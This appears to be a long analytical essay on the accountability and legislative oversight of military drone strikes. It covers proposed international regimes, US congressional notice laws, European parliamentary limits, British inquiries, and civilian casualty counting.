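The Assembly would choose an **Ombudsperson** in consultation with the Council. People who claimed that a state had wrongly targeted them or their associates could complain directly to the Ombudsperson. So could other states, relevant non-governmental organisations, and drone operators or anyone else in the chain of command. The Ombudsperson could publicise any complaint and start a process leading to compensation. In Just Security, Buchanan and Keohane write that the Ombudsperson's systematic monitoring after strikes is "at the heart" of the proposal.

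Each member state would also have a **national supervisory body** to make sure the state followed the rules it had adopted. Buchanan and Keohane call such a set of rules a template. Any five states could propose one, as could the Ombudsperson or Council members from at least five states, and each government would publicly adopt one of the proposed templates. Drone operators would answer to their own government, which would answer to the regime. Several templates could coexist, because nobody yet knew which rules worked best and because states that distrust each other were unlikely to agree on a single set. The drawback is that a reluctant government could pick the mildest template.

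Suppose a member state wants to kill the leader of an armed group in another country. Ideally, that country's government consents in writing beforehand. If it does not, the attacking state takes on extra duties. It must publish its targeting criteria and explain how they satisfy distinction, proportionality and military necessity. It must let drone operators refuse or call off a strike they believe violates these principles, and must show that it has told them they may do this. An operator who is inappropriately penalized for refusing can go to the Ombudsperson. If the other country has no functioning government, the attacking state must also explain publicly, in advance, why military necessity justifies using drones there.

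After the strike, the state has two weeks to give a plausible public reason for acting without consent, and it must cooperate in good faith if the Ombudsperson organises an inquiry into that reason. It must also explain its choice of target.

Every strike, with or without consent, requires a written record. The record includes an estimate, made at the time, of how many people the strike killed and wounded and how many of them were legitimate targets. The state must then look for further information and try to explain any difference between its earlier and later figures. The Ombudsperson receives these records and sends them to the other members.

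The national supervisory body would periodically review the state's records and procedures. Independent experts, human rights groups and members of the Ombudsperson's staff would help review the procedures, and the results would be public. At least every five years, the state would have to defend its template and its adherence to it before the other members in a public session. Buchanan and Keohane took this idea from the United Nations Human Rights Council. The Transnational Council could choose up to ten non-governmental participants for each session.

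The written records would provide much of the information needed to review drone use as a whole. A mistake like the bombing of the wedding party at Deh Bala would appear in them as a discrepancy that the state had to explain. But the state would write its own records, and no part of the regime would have mandatory powers over it. The Ombudsperson could not compel a government to hand over the video or intelligence behind a strike.

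Buchanan and Keohane's regime also assumes continuous human control. They suspend judgement on fully autonomous lethal drones because they do not know enough about what such drones can do. The Stimson task force left autonomous weapons to a possible later report, and the Stimson Center's *An Action Plan on U.S. Drone Policy* (2018) again largely set the question aside. Under Buchanan and Keohane's rules, a state must explain why it chose a target, but need not record what software proposed or how long the approving officer had to consider it. An overseer who suspected that the officer's approval was only nominal would need both facts.

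### Objections to the regime

The political scientist Neta Crawford objected that the regime covers only drones. The United States has also carried out targeted killings with cruise missiles and special forces, and she saw no compelling reason to treat these differently. She feared that a regime for drones might make targeted killing in general respectable while leaving the other methods unregulated. Whetham also sees targeted killing, not the aircraft, as the real problem. Rules about drones would add scrutiny to ordinary strikes, which by his account already went through several checks, but would not cover a government that sent commandos to kill a particular person.

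Buchanan and Keohane concede that none of the moral and legal disputes they discuss is unique to drones. They argue for starting with drones because they are cheap and hard to detect, which makes misuse more likely. This is a fair reason for paying special attention to drones, but not for ignoring cruise missiles, which Crawford mentions. Those are also unmanned, and people on the ground sometimes mistake their strikes for drone attacks. The Stimson commission would have avoided part of the problem, because the task force wanted it to consider targeted killings by any means, including special forces raids.

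In *The Informal Regulation of Drones and the Formal Legal Regulation of War* (2015), Janina Dill asked how informal rules for drones would relate to existing law. If the rules are weaker than the law, they may undermine whatever compliance there is. If they are stricter, states are less likely to accept them, and somebody must explain why only drones deserve stricter rules. If they merely repeat the law, they seem redundant. Dill also points out that the more unusual drones are, the easier it is to justify separate rules for them, but the less those rules help to regulate war in general.

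Buchanan and Keohane argue that the regime makes no exception to the laws of war and would help states comply with them. Most of what they add is procedural, such as duties to publish, explain and record. A deadline for explaining an attack adds to existing law, unlike a rule that restates the ban on attacking civilians. Dill allows that, if drones do raise unique problems, it could be worthwhile to restate existing obligations in a way that makes compliance more likely. Her second difficulty remains, because a government that resists stricter limits on force may resist disclosure just as strongly.

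She also worried that rules for a single technology might prevent broader norms, or even new law. Buchanan and Keohane call it utopian to think their regime would hinder a stronger, legally binding one. China, India, Russia and the United States had not joined even the agreement against landmines, which are much less valuable weapons than drones.

Crawford also thought that Buchanan and Keohane should have started at the national level. Since only one country was using drones for targeted killing, she argued, it should first build a strong, open system of its own, which could then become the model for an international regime. Buchanan and Keohane drew the opposite conclusion from American secrecy, arguing that if a liberal democracy with an active civil society had not managed to make its drone use transparent, more authoritarian states were even less likely to do so.

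Events have weakened Crawford's premise. *Grading the Obama Administration's Progress on Drone Policy* (Stohl 2016) reports that by early 2016 at least nine countries were thought to have armed drones, and up to six to have used them in combat. But Crawford's point about the United States still matters, because Buchanan and Keohane expected it to lead the regime, and a government that will not show its records to its own public is unlikely to found a body that would show them to other governments.

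Crawford also criticized the case for drones themselves. She thought that Buchanan and Keohane took the effectiveness of the strikes for granted and should have compared them with other ways of killing a particular person, such as a sniper or a raid, which would almost certainly harm fewer bystanders than a missile. For Yemen, she cited the Long War Journal, which she believes undercounts civilian deaths. It recorded 107 drone strikes from 2002 to late 2014, which killed 105 civilians and 538 militants, so civilians made up 16% of the dead. She also cited research on Pakistan that found terrorist violence fell for about a week after a strike, and other studies that found little effect or an increase in militancy.

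Buchanan and Keohane rely on the claim that drones are comparatively discriminating, but the case for their proposed regime does not depend entirely on it. If Crawford is right that drone strikes do more harm than good, there is even more reason to make states keep the records that would show it.

### Missile controls and the UN sanctions list

Buchanan and Keohane support their design with two precedents. They consider the closest analogy to be the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement created in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles and their technology. It had 34 members when they wrote. In 2002, almost all of its members developed a code of conduct against the spread of ballistic missiles, which suggests that states can begin with a loose arrangement and add norms later.

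The comparison with missile controls is weakest where the proposed drone regime is most ambitious. Missile controls restrict what a state sells to others, whereas Buchanan and Keohane want states to disclose how they use their own weapons, which they acknowledge is politically more sensitive. They also acknowledge that enforcement of the missile controls relies largely on American sanctions. Under the drone regime, the United States would at first be the main state under review, and no one else could easily enforce the rules.

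It is also unclear how well export rules would attract members. Buchanan and Keohane would let members transfer lethal drones only to other members, to give states that want to buy them a reason to join. The Missile Technology Control Regime already restricts exports of the largest drones, and the Stimson Center task force asked whether this encouraged foreign manufacturers by keeping American companies out of the market. A state that can buy drones from a non-member or build its own would lose little by staying out.

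The model for the Ombudsperson is an office that the UN Security Council created in 2009. Under Resolution 1267, the Council imposes sanctions on people it associates with terrorism, and the office reviews claims that the Council has listed someone wrongly. Buchanan and Keohane describe the first Ombudsperson in that office, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, as quite effective. She obtained information from governments, and 26 people had come off the list by 2013. One of them was Yassin Abdullah Kadi, who had taken his case to the European Court of Justice.

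Prost's record shows that one official with a small mandate can get governments to share security information. But the people who came to her were alive, knew they were on the list, and wanted to be removed from it, which the Council could grant. The relatives of someone killed by a drone may not know which state was responsible, and no finding can reverse the strike. Prost also dealt with a list that the Security Council controlled, whereas the drone Ombudsperson would be asking governments to disclose operations they regard as their own affair. The analogy works better for drone operators who refuse an order, because they are alive, know who punished them, and could still have the penalty lifted.

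### What became of the proposals

The United States did not create the commission that Hayden and the Stimson task force had wanted. In February 2016, the Stimson Center published a report card on the Obama administration and gave it an F for oversight and accountability, partly because there was no independent commission. Rachel Stohl, the report card's main author, wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had done any work towards one. Stimson was grading progress on its own recommendations and used only public information, so it could have missed work done in secret, though it would almost certainly have known about a commission that published annual reports.

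Stohl then listed six steps the administration could still take before Obama left office. These included releasing the rules for strikes, the legal reasoning behind them and figures on past strikes, but not setting up a commission.

The administration partly took several of these steps. In July 2016, Obama ordered annual public reports on strikes outside areas of active hostilities and on the combatants and civilians they killed. A lawsuit led to the release of an edited version of his 2013 rules, and in December the administration published an account of its legal framework. These measures gave outsiders more information but no new right to check it against government files. By June 2018, the Stimson Center found that President Trump's administration was reducing oversight and transparency.

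The drone board also remained a proposal, and the agency that Medine chaired never took on the review of targets.

States did not set up the Drone Accountability Regime either. In October 2016, the United States and other countries issued a joint declaration on the export and later use of armed drones, as a first step towards international standards. The declaration did not provide for an Ombudsperson, and a small group of governments was still drafting the standards in June 2018. Scholars paid more attention to Buchanan and Keohane's proposal than governments did. The University of Arizona's research database lists 47 citations of *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*. Buchanan and Keohane had argued that even if nobody adopted the proposal, it could be valuable as a standard for judging existing arrangements.

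Lewis's approach had somewhat more success. Little of his 2018 analysis for the Pentagon reportedly remained in the final text, but the RAND and CNA assessments of 2022 looked for patterns across many cases, as he had urged. They covered the Pentagon's handling of civilian harm but not the CIA's drone campaign.

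## What legislatures are allowed to see

No government set up the proposed commissions or the international ombudsperson, so outside review of secret drone operations falls mainly to legislative committees, whose members may read files that the public can't. How much they see, and how soon, often depends more on which organisation carried out a strike than on the strike itself.

In the United States, most of the rules are in two parts of the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes. Title 10 covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers intelligence agencies such as the CIA.

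### Notice of military operations

Under section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate in writing within 48 hours after any "sensitive military operation". The term covers lethal or capture operations against specific individuals by American forces or by a foreign partner working with them. It also covers operations in self-defence or in defence of partners, and rescues of people held by hostile forces. The section does not mention drones, so the secretary must report a commando raid on a named person as well as a drone strike. It is less clear whether he must report a strike on unidentified people targeted only because they behaved like fighters.

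The committees receive the notice after the operation, so they cannot use it to object beforehand. Section 130f also does not list what the notice must contain, so a notice could give the target and the date without mentioning that software had proposed the target. The secretary writes the procedures and has to tell the committees about any change at least 14 days before adopting it. Members can ask for the video, the intelligence or the estimate of civilian harm, but the section does not entitle them to any of these.

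Congress has strengthened this duty since passing the law in December 2013. At first the secretary had to give notice "promptly", with no deadline, and only of operations outside a theatre of major hostilities. Congress added the 48-hour limit in 2016. From 2018 the section excluded Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq by name, which left out the air war against Islamic State. Congress removed that exclusion in December 2021.

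A dispute over American strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats showed that a right to notice may not let legislators see what happened. They already had a statutory right to notice, but the armed services committees also wanted unedited video of the strikes. PBS's *What's in the massive spending bill giving the military more funding* reported that senators had the necessary clearance, but that access depended on whether the Defense Department chose to show them the video. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Bill Mandates Hegseth Briefings on Drug-Boat Strikes* (2025) described a compromise defence bill that would withhold a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the video, and would require him to brief lawmakers. Air Force Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release* (2025) reported that the House approved the bill by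 312 votes to 112, and that lawmakers also used it to seek the orders to use lethal force.

Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called the year-old campaign unauthorized in the committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on One Year of SOUTHCOM Boat Strikes* (2026). More information would not have settled whether the strikes should continue.

### Notice of covert action

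Covert action is activity meant to influence conditions abroad while the American government conceals its role. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the president to determine in a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, and agencies may not spend money on a covert action without one.

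Full prior notice has two exceptions. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both houses and each party's senior member on each intelligence committee. He must give reasons in writing, and within 180 days he must either open the finding to all committee members or explain again why he will not. The president may also act without prior notice, but must then report "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave none.

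Presidents have delayed notifying Congress in the past. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) recounts that Jimmy Carter did not tell Congress in advance about the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Ronald Reagan's administration did not tell Congress that it was funding rebels in Nicaragua with money diverted from arms sales to Iran. After each episode, Congress passed laws that tightened the reporting rules.

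Congress can be told about a covert drone programme in advance without being told about each strike beforehand, because one presidential finding can authorise a campaign that lasts for years. The president must also report any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. One factor the president has to consider is whether the undertaking involves a significant risk of loss of life, which every missile strike does. But the president decides what counts as significant, and could presumably treat a series of strikes as one undertaking.

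The intelligence committees have a stronger claim to documents than section 130f gives the defence committees. Agencies must hand over any material on a covert action that either committee requests for its work, subject to "due regard" for protecting sources and other exceptionally sensitive matters. In 2010 Congress specified that this includes the legal basis for the action. Even so, the executive branch at first refused to share its legal opinions on the 2011 drone strike in Yemen that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, arguing that they were privileged legal advice. CNAS recounts that the White House gave way when it feared Congress would otherwise delay John Brennan's confirmation as CIA director.

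### When drones move between the CIA and the military

The same model of drone can fire the same missile under the rules for covert action or those for military activities. The definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities". DeVine explains that these take place under a military chain of command, as part of a current or expected conflict in which the United States publicly acknowledges its overall role, though the particular operation may still be secret. Moving a drone programme from the CIA to the military therefore changes who reviews it and when.

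| | Covert action by the CIA | Sensitive military operation |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice | Intelligence committees | Armed services and appropriations committees |
| When | Normally before the action begins | Within 48 hours after the operation |
| What the notice covers | A finding, which may authorise a whole programme | One operation |
| Right to documents | Material the committees request, with exceptions for secrecy | None stated in section 130f |

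*With less oversight, activists fear more civilian casualties from drone strikes* (Dilanian and Regan, 2015) describes how staff of the intelligence committees reviewed CIA drone strikes. In 2010 the CIA was carrying out more than two strikes a week in Pakistan. Committee staff began driving to CIA headquarters, where they watched video of each strike in Pakistan and Yemen and read the intelligence behind it. They examined claims of civilian deaths and asked whether the decision to fire had met President Obama's "near certainty" standard.

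By late 2015 the CIA was down to about one drone strike a month. Military special operations forces were flying most of the missions to kill senior militants, in Iraq and Syria, and were killing one about every two days. Congressional staff did not watch these strikes or examine the details of each. Obama had argued that the military, not a secret intelligence agency, should be the main instrument of lethal force, but an unintended result of the shift was that Congress examined strikes less closely.

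Members of Congress disagreed about how much this mattered. Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said he had never met resistance when the committee wanted to look further into a strike. Senator Angus King, who sat on the armed services and intelligence committees, thought the two kinds of scrutiny were "not that different". Thornberry was defending his own committee's work, and some of the people who worried about the change were CIA officials, whose agency had been losing the mission.

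The number of strikes may explain as much as the choice of agency. A few staff members can review two videos a week, but the air campaign in Iraq and Syria had already involved some 9,000 strikes by drones and crewed aircraft, and officials saw no reason to give the drone strikes more attention than the others. However, special operations forces carried out only about 45 missions against senior militants in three months, and staff could probably have reviewed those as they had reviewed the CIA's.

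The law now also requires written notice of such missions in Iraq and Syria, but it does not require anyone to watch the video. The older practice of watching video at CIA headquarters depended on staff who were willing to go there.

Split jurisdiction also leads to rivalry between committees, which, according to CNAS, lobby the executive branch to withhold information from one another. The Defense Department may go to great lengths to help the armed services committees but refuse a request from the intelligence committees. The director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense run separate systems for restricting the most sensitive information, so staff cleared for one may be shut out of the other. An overseer that an agency briefs behind closed doors for years may also come to see things as the agency does. These rules would also give officials a reason to assign a strike to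 the agency with the more lenient overseers, as the Stimson Center's task force feared.

### Committees that may not examine current operations

In several other democracies, the laws that give legislators access to secrets also bar them from examining particular operations. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules, which mostly concern committees that oversee intelligence agencies. It suggests that the exclusions exist because governments agreed to open their files on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess operations under way.

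In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament can normally consider a particular operation only if both it and the prime minister are satisfied that the matter "is not part of any ongoing intelligence or security operation". The prime minister therefore helps decide whether the committee may examine the prime minister's own government.

Australia's rule is stricter. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security has no power to review particular operations of the agencies it oversees, whether they are planned, under way or already finished.

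The French parliamentary delegation on intelligence is not allowed to receive information about current operations or the instructions public authorities have given for them. An overseer would need those instructions to know who approved an operation and within what limits.

Canada's limits on reviewing current operations are milder. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless it is ongoing and the responsible minister decides that a review would harm national security. The minister must then give reasons, and must allow the review once the operation ends. This protects secrecy during the operation but leaves a record of the refusal and the reasons for it. The committee could still wait a long time, because a drone campaign may last for years and a minister might treat all of it as one operation.

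In Germany the obstacle is jurisdiction. The Parliamentary Oversight Panel oversees the foreign, domestic and military intelligence services but not the cyber forces of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. Military operations therefore fall outside its remit, even after they end. Even for the intelligence services, the government may withhold information from the panel about matters at the core of its executive responsibility. The Bundeswehr is still subject to parliamentary oversight, but not by this panel, which has special access to secrets.

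### Six bodies and one autonomous deployment

Malik and colleagues examined which existing bodies could lawfully be told that a state had just authorised a particular autonomous cyber weapon. They scored six bodies on five criteria: a legal right to classified material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings, and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. The last column below gives their conclusion about notice of a particular operation.

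| Body | Legal right to classified material | Can compel evidence | Closed sessions | Public findings | Notice of a particular current operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, edited | Barred |
| US intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Possible for covert action |
| Indian Standing Committee on Defence | No | No | No | No | No right to it |
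| German oversight panel | Government must inform it but may refuse | No | Yes | Limited | Outside its remit if military |
| French delegation | Yes | Limited | Yes | Limited | Barred |
| Australian joint committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barred |

Five of the six bodies have some legal access to secrets and can meet in private, which Malik and colleagues first found encouraging. They changed their minds when they looked at particular operations. At most one body, the pair of American intelligence committees that the study counts as one, could receive the notice. Even that pair could expect it only for covert action under Title 50, because military operations under Title 10 go to other committees. The British and Australian committees scored highest on general powers but are the most clearly barred from receiving it.

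Malik and colleagues coded the six bodies themselves from the statutes. To check their coding, they had three separate instances of a large language model score the bodies on the same dimensions, and also on whether each body could receive material about a particular current or proposed operation. The instances agreed well overall (Fleiss kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but poorly on the power to compel evidence (0.24). Their scores matched the human coding exactly only 53% of the time, though they were within one step of it 94% of the time, and they tended to be stricter.

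On the further question, all three instances returned yes for the United States, partly for Germany and no for the rest. Their agreement gives some support to the main finding, but copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not replace a second human coder, and that a specialist might read the German law differently.

Some of the study's findings on cyber weapons also apply to drones. The British, Australian and French exclusions cover operations of any kind within those committees' remits, so they would also restrict review of an intelligence agency's part in a drone strike. The "at most one" result applies less well, because in Britain the air force flies the armed drones, and the study did not score the parliamentary committees that oversee the armed forces. Nor did it score the American defence committees, which already receive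 notice of individual strikes.

### A notice within 72 hours of authorisation

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a designated legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive cyber deployments. The rule would cover systems that can act without a person approving each engagement in real time and that might affect civilian infrastructure. It would exclude purely defensive tools.

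The government would confirm that it had established who deployed and commanded the system, and that somebody had assessed proportionality. It would describe the range of targets and the foreseeable collateral effects, but would not have to hand over the underlying evidence. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session and would publish an edited summary. If the operation was still running, the minister could postpone the committee's full review, as in Canada, but would have to give reasons and allow the review when the operation ended.

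The private questioning is meant to keep officials honest in the notices. An official can easily write that "a proportionality assessment was conducted", but a false account is harder to keep up when a committee asks what the reviewer read, which factors they weighed and who signed the result. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the notice works as a fire alarm and the questioning as a police patrol. Legislators tend to avoid patrols, so they may not do the questioning. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of their idea in secret oversight.

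A government could also avoid triggering the duty to notify. In the basic version of the proposal, notice is due once the state has determined internally who is responsible for commanding the deployment, so an executive that never makes this determination never has to notify anybody. Malik and colleagues call this the mechanism's real vulnerability. They propose drafting the law so that the duty begins with the authorisation, which the government cannot skip if it wants the operation to go ahead.

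That closes the most obvious gap, but officials would still decide whether a system counted as autonomous or defensive, and they might sign one broad authorisation for a whole campaign.

If a rule defined autonomous drones as armed drones that select and attack targets by themselves, it would not cover a drone whose operator approves each target that software proposes, even if the operator had only a few seconds to look. To cover such nominal approval, the drafters would also have to include decision-support systems.

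Autonomous drones would also change the timing of notices to legislatures. In dynamic targeting, staff may authorise a strike only minutes before the crew fires, so a notice 72 hours later would nearly always come after the attack. For an autonomous drone, the important authorisation might be the decision to send it into an area with permission to attack a certain kind of target. A committee could learn about that decision while the drone was still in use, but the notice could not name the people the drone would attack.

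### Single notices and quarterly summaries

A legislature can ask for a notice of each operation, to examine individual decisions, or for a periodic summary, to follow trends. Suppose a force authorises 40 autonomous deployments in one quarter and 60 in the next, and reports two harmful incidents in each quarter. A summary would show that use had grown by half and that the rate of known harm had fallen from 5% to about 3%. It would not show that an officer had authorised one of the 60 over a crowded town on the word of a single informer, which a notice could show if it had to state the grounds for the decision.

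A committee can compile a summary from notices of individual drone operations if officials record the same facts each time, but it cannot work back from a summary to a single authorisation. A committee that receives only notices may still read them one by one and never compile them. By 2015, Congress was asking for both written notice of each mission to kill or capture someone outside war zones and a classified quarterly briefing on those operations.

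Malik and colleagues contrast two kinds of reporting under American law, the 48-hour notice of an attack on a named person and the quarterly briefing that Congress receives on military cyber operations. They conclude that the briefing cannot reveal any particular autonomous deployment.

Sections 395 and 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code also require the secretary of defense to notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours after the military conducts a sensitive cyber operation or uses as a weapon a cyber capability it has approved for that purpose. "Sensitive" operations include those with a medium or high estimate of collateral effects, if they target a terrorist group or country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. Both sections exempt covert action and some training exercises.

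American law on cyber operations is therefore closer to the law on drone strikes than Malik and colleagues suggest. Their proposal would still add something, because both existing notices come after the operation, and neither section requires the secretary to explain who authorised it or how anyone weighed the likely harm.

### Armed drones in Europe

European parliaments have much less experience of armed drones than Congress. *Military drones in Europe* (Dorsey and Amaral, 2021), a Chatham House study, found that only Britain, France, Serbia and Ukraine were confirmed to have them. Britain carried out its first drone strike in Afghanistan in 2008, and France carried out its first in Mali in December 2019, days after arming its fleet. Italy had received American permission in 2015 to arm its drones, but nobody outside the government knew whether it had done so.

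A parliament can also decide whether the armed forces should have armed drones at all. In December 2019 the German Bundestag rejected a motion to buy them by 526 votes to 69 and, in the same session, a motion to outlaw them by 485 to 54. Support for arming drones later grew, and in 2022 Germany approved weapons for the Heron TP drones it was leasing from Israel.

Parliaments have had more trouble finding out how governments use drones they already own. In February 2020 the British Ministry of Defence confirmed that Reapers were flying missions outside the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but would not say where or why. It was very hard for Members of Parliament to question the legality of a mission without knowing which country it was in. The government had already refused to give the Intelligence and Security Committee key documents on the strike that killed Reyaad Khan.

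The figures a ministry releases may not help much either. The British ministry reported that the country's airstrikes between 2014 and 2019, including those by crewed aircraft, killed or injured 4,315 Islamic State fighters and killed one civilian. Dorsey and Amaral note that critics took the civilian figure as a sign of inadequate investigation. The ministry has no central register of incidents, so even a committee with full access would not have a complete list.

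Other European governments help with American strikes but do not hold the files on them. The Ramstein air base in Germany relays signals between American operators and drones over countries such as Yemen. After a 2012 strike in Yemen killed three members of the bin Ali Jaber family, a lawsuit challenged the German government's role. A court in Münster ruled in 2019 that Germany must act to ensure that the United States respected international law when using the base. A higher court overturned the ruling in 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a further complaint in July 2025. Italy has more direct control over the Sigonella base in Sicily, where American armed drones need the Italian government's authorisation to take off. Civil society groups have had to request access to the legal framework for these flights.

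Dorsey and Amaral recommended that European states agree on shared guidance under which governments would publish their legal and policy rules for armed drones, explain how they decide on strikes, and report the age, identity and affiliation of intended targets where they could. Dorsey and Amaral thought a binding agreement would be stronger but might stall because EU members were unlikely to agree on one. Published rules would give a parliament a standard for judging strikes, but the British committee would still need the prime minister's agreement to examine a current operation, and the French delegation would still not receive the instructions behind one.

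## What reviews after the fact have found

Legislators who are not allowed to examine an operation while it is under way can sometimes review it afterwards. A review comes too late for the people a strike has killed, but reviewers can establish what happened and press the government to change its rules. Britain and the United States have both held such reviews, and the outcomes of most are now known.

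### How a review proceeds

A review's scope limits what it can find. After a British drone killed Reyaad Khan in Raqqa, Syria, in 2015, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry and reported in *The Government’s policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016). The committee's terms of appointment exclude individual cases, so it considered the strike only for what it revealed about the policy. It asked what the policy was, what law justified it, how the government decided to kill someone, and how anyone could hold ministers to account. It left other committees to consider whether such killings were effective.

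Reviewers then gather records and question witnesses. The committee had the power to require documents. It received 20 written submissions and visited RAF Waddington, one of the bases from which crews fly Reapers. At its first hearing it questioned a lawyer from the campaign group Reprieve, a philosopher who had served in the Royal Marines, and Sir David Omand. The defence secretary, Michael Fallon, appeared a week later, the only one of the four witnesses to speak for the government.

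Reviewers then have to compare what officials say with other evidence. In this case the government had contradicted itself. On 7 September 2015 the prime minister told the Commons that the strike was not part of the coalition's war against Islamic State in Syria. On the same day, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations described it as collective self-defence of Iraq, which would make it part of a war Britain was already fighting. In a review of casualties, the outside evidence is more often a visit to the site or a list of the dead compiled by local people.

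Finally, the reviewers publish their findings, the government replies, and somebody later checks whether it has kept its promises. British ministers by convention answer a select committee within about two months, but there is no similar convention of returning to the subject five years later, when the committee members and ministers may all have changed.

### Three British inquiries

Ministers told the Joint Committee that they had no "targeted killing" policy. The committee concluded that the government did have a policy of using lethal force abroad, outside armed conflict, as a last resort against people planning an imminent attack on Britain. Fallon confirmed this. The committee accepted that Khan's death was part of the existing armed conflict with Islamic State, so it was mainly worried about later strikes in places such as Libya.

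The committee's main dispute with the government was about which law would apply to a strike outside armed conflict. The government argued that such a strike would be lawful if it complied with the laws of war. The committee called this a misconception, because the laws of war by definition do not apply outside a war. It said the stricter right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights would apply instead. If the government was wrong, drone crews and ministers might risk prosecution for murder. The committee also warned that too loose a reading of "imminent" could make any member of Islamic State, anywhere, a lawful target.

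In January 2017, the attorney general gave a speech explaining the government's reading of "imminent". The committee had asked for this explanation eight months earlier and probably helped bring it about. But the explanation did not narrow the policy. A later parliamentary inquiry called the government's reading "expansive" and asked it to reconsider.

The committee also wanted an independent investigation of each killing. It thought a coroner's inquest was unlikely and would be inadequate, because coroners have no security clearance and cannot hear secret evidence in closed session. It recommended a larger role for the Intelligence and Security Committee.

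That committee published its own report on the Raqqa strike in April 2017. Its members had seen intelligence about Khan and concluded that he posed a very serious threat. But the government had withheld key documents about the decision, so they could not judge how ministers had weighed the alternatives to killing him.

Other strikes received even less scrutiny. American drones killed two more British nationals in Syria in 2015, Junaid Hussain on 24 August and Mohammed Emwazi on 12 November. The prime minister said that British agencies had worked "hand in glove" with the Americans to find Emwazi. The Joint Committee asked how the government ensured that countries receiving its intelligence would use it lawfully, and got no answer. The law limited the Intelligence and Security Committee's power to examine such an operation, and those limits depend partly on the prime minister's agreement.

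The third inquiry, *The UK's Use of Armed Drones* (2018), concentrated on this kind of cooperation. It came from the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Drones, an informal group of members of both houses. The defence scholar Michael Clarke chaired its panel. Its witnesses included two air marshals, a retired general, investigative journalists and Larry Lewis, the American analyst of civilian casualties. The group considered Britain's earlier record a model of responsible use, but thought that secrecy and the killings in Syria had compromised it since 2015.

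The all-party group found that no parliamentary body had a mandate to examine armed drone policy as a whole. The limits of the inquiries support this finding. The Joint Committee did not have the intelligence when it studied the policy, and the Intelligence and Security Committee, which studied the intelligence, did not have all the papers on the decision. The all-party group's inquiry was the broadest, but the group had no right to demand documents. It proposed three ways to fill the gap: a wider mandate for the Intelligence and Security Committee, a new task group drawn from several committees, or an independent reviewer like the one who reports on Britain's terrorism laws. It also wanted automatic scrutiny of the intelligence and legal basis after any strike that Parliament had not approved.

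None of the group's 19 recommendations mentions autonomous weapons, although the group took evidence from Stuart Russell, a prominent artificial intelligence researcher, and devoted part of a chapter to the subject. In the closest recommendations, the group asked for the government's policy on military drone technology to be published and for Parliament to be told what the government was doing to develop common rules with its allies. In his foreword, Clarke hoped for an international protocol on drone technology comparable to the 1997 treaty against landmines.

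All-party groups have no official standing in Parliament, and ministers do not have to reply to them formally. The Ministry of Defence had already stated in its 2017 doctrine manual that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

### One civilian and 3,762 weapons

The all-party group's best-known figure is that British forces had fired 3,762 weapons in Iraq and Syria and acknowledged one civilian casualty. This is more useful as evidence of how the ministry counted casualties than as a measure of precision, because a true toll that low would be astonishing.

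If each British strike used three weapons, as a rough estimate, there were about 1,250 strikes. The American-led coalition, to which Britain belonged, acknowledged civilian deaths in about one strike in 157. At that rate, about eight British strikes would have killed civilians, and the chance that no more than one did would be about three in a thousand. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal found on the ground in Iraq that one strike in five had killed civilians. At that rate, 250 British strikes would have done so.

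It is much more likely that the ministry missed cases than that British crews harmed civilians only once, which would make them eight times as safe as the coalition believed itself to be. The true number could well be lower than eight, though, because British crews may have been more careful than their allies or attacked more isolated targets.

The one civilian death the ministry acknowledged suggests how it missed others. In March 2018 a civilian on a motorbike rode into the target area of a Reaper strike in Syria at the last moment, in view of the drone's camera. A camera cannot show a family inside a building, and British troops did not usually visit the site afterwards. If analysts also assumed that the men inside were fighters, none of the family's deaths would be counted. The ministry's figure of one therefore includes only deaths that it could detect from the air and was prepared to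 accept as civilian.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Drones reached much the same conclusion. It asked the ministry to urgently re-evaluate how it calculated casualties in "air-only" operations, and to publish its guidance on who counts as a civilian. The ministry's count of civilian casualties was still one at the end of 2019, and its own consultant later found that it kept no central register of allegations. The ministry did commission that study, though, and published a summary of it in 2026.

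### American casualty figures

In the United States, executive orders and statutes require the government to count civilian casualties. President Obama's order of July 2016 required the military to review incidents that harmed civilians, using information from all relevant sources, and to try to prevent further harm. It also required the government to publish annual figures on strikes outside areas of active hostilities, including those by the CIA.

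President Trump revoked the second part of Obama's order in March 2019. His administration called it superfluous because Congress had since ordered the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties every year. But the Pentagon's report covers only military operations, so the public figures no longer include the CIA's strikes. The first part of the order remains in force.

The annual totals have varied widely. Dawn's *US military releases civilian casualty figures for 2018* gives nearly 800 civilian deaths for 2017 and figures that add up to 120 for 2018, far fewer than outside monitors had counted. The Department of Defense acknowledged two deaths for 2024 and 153 for 2025.

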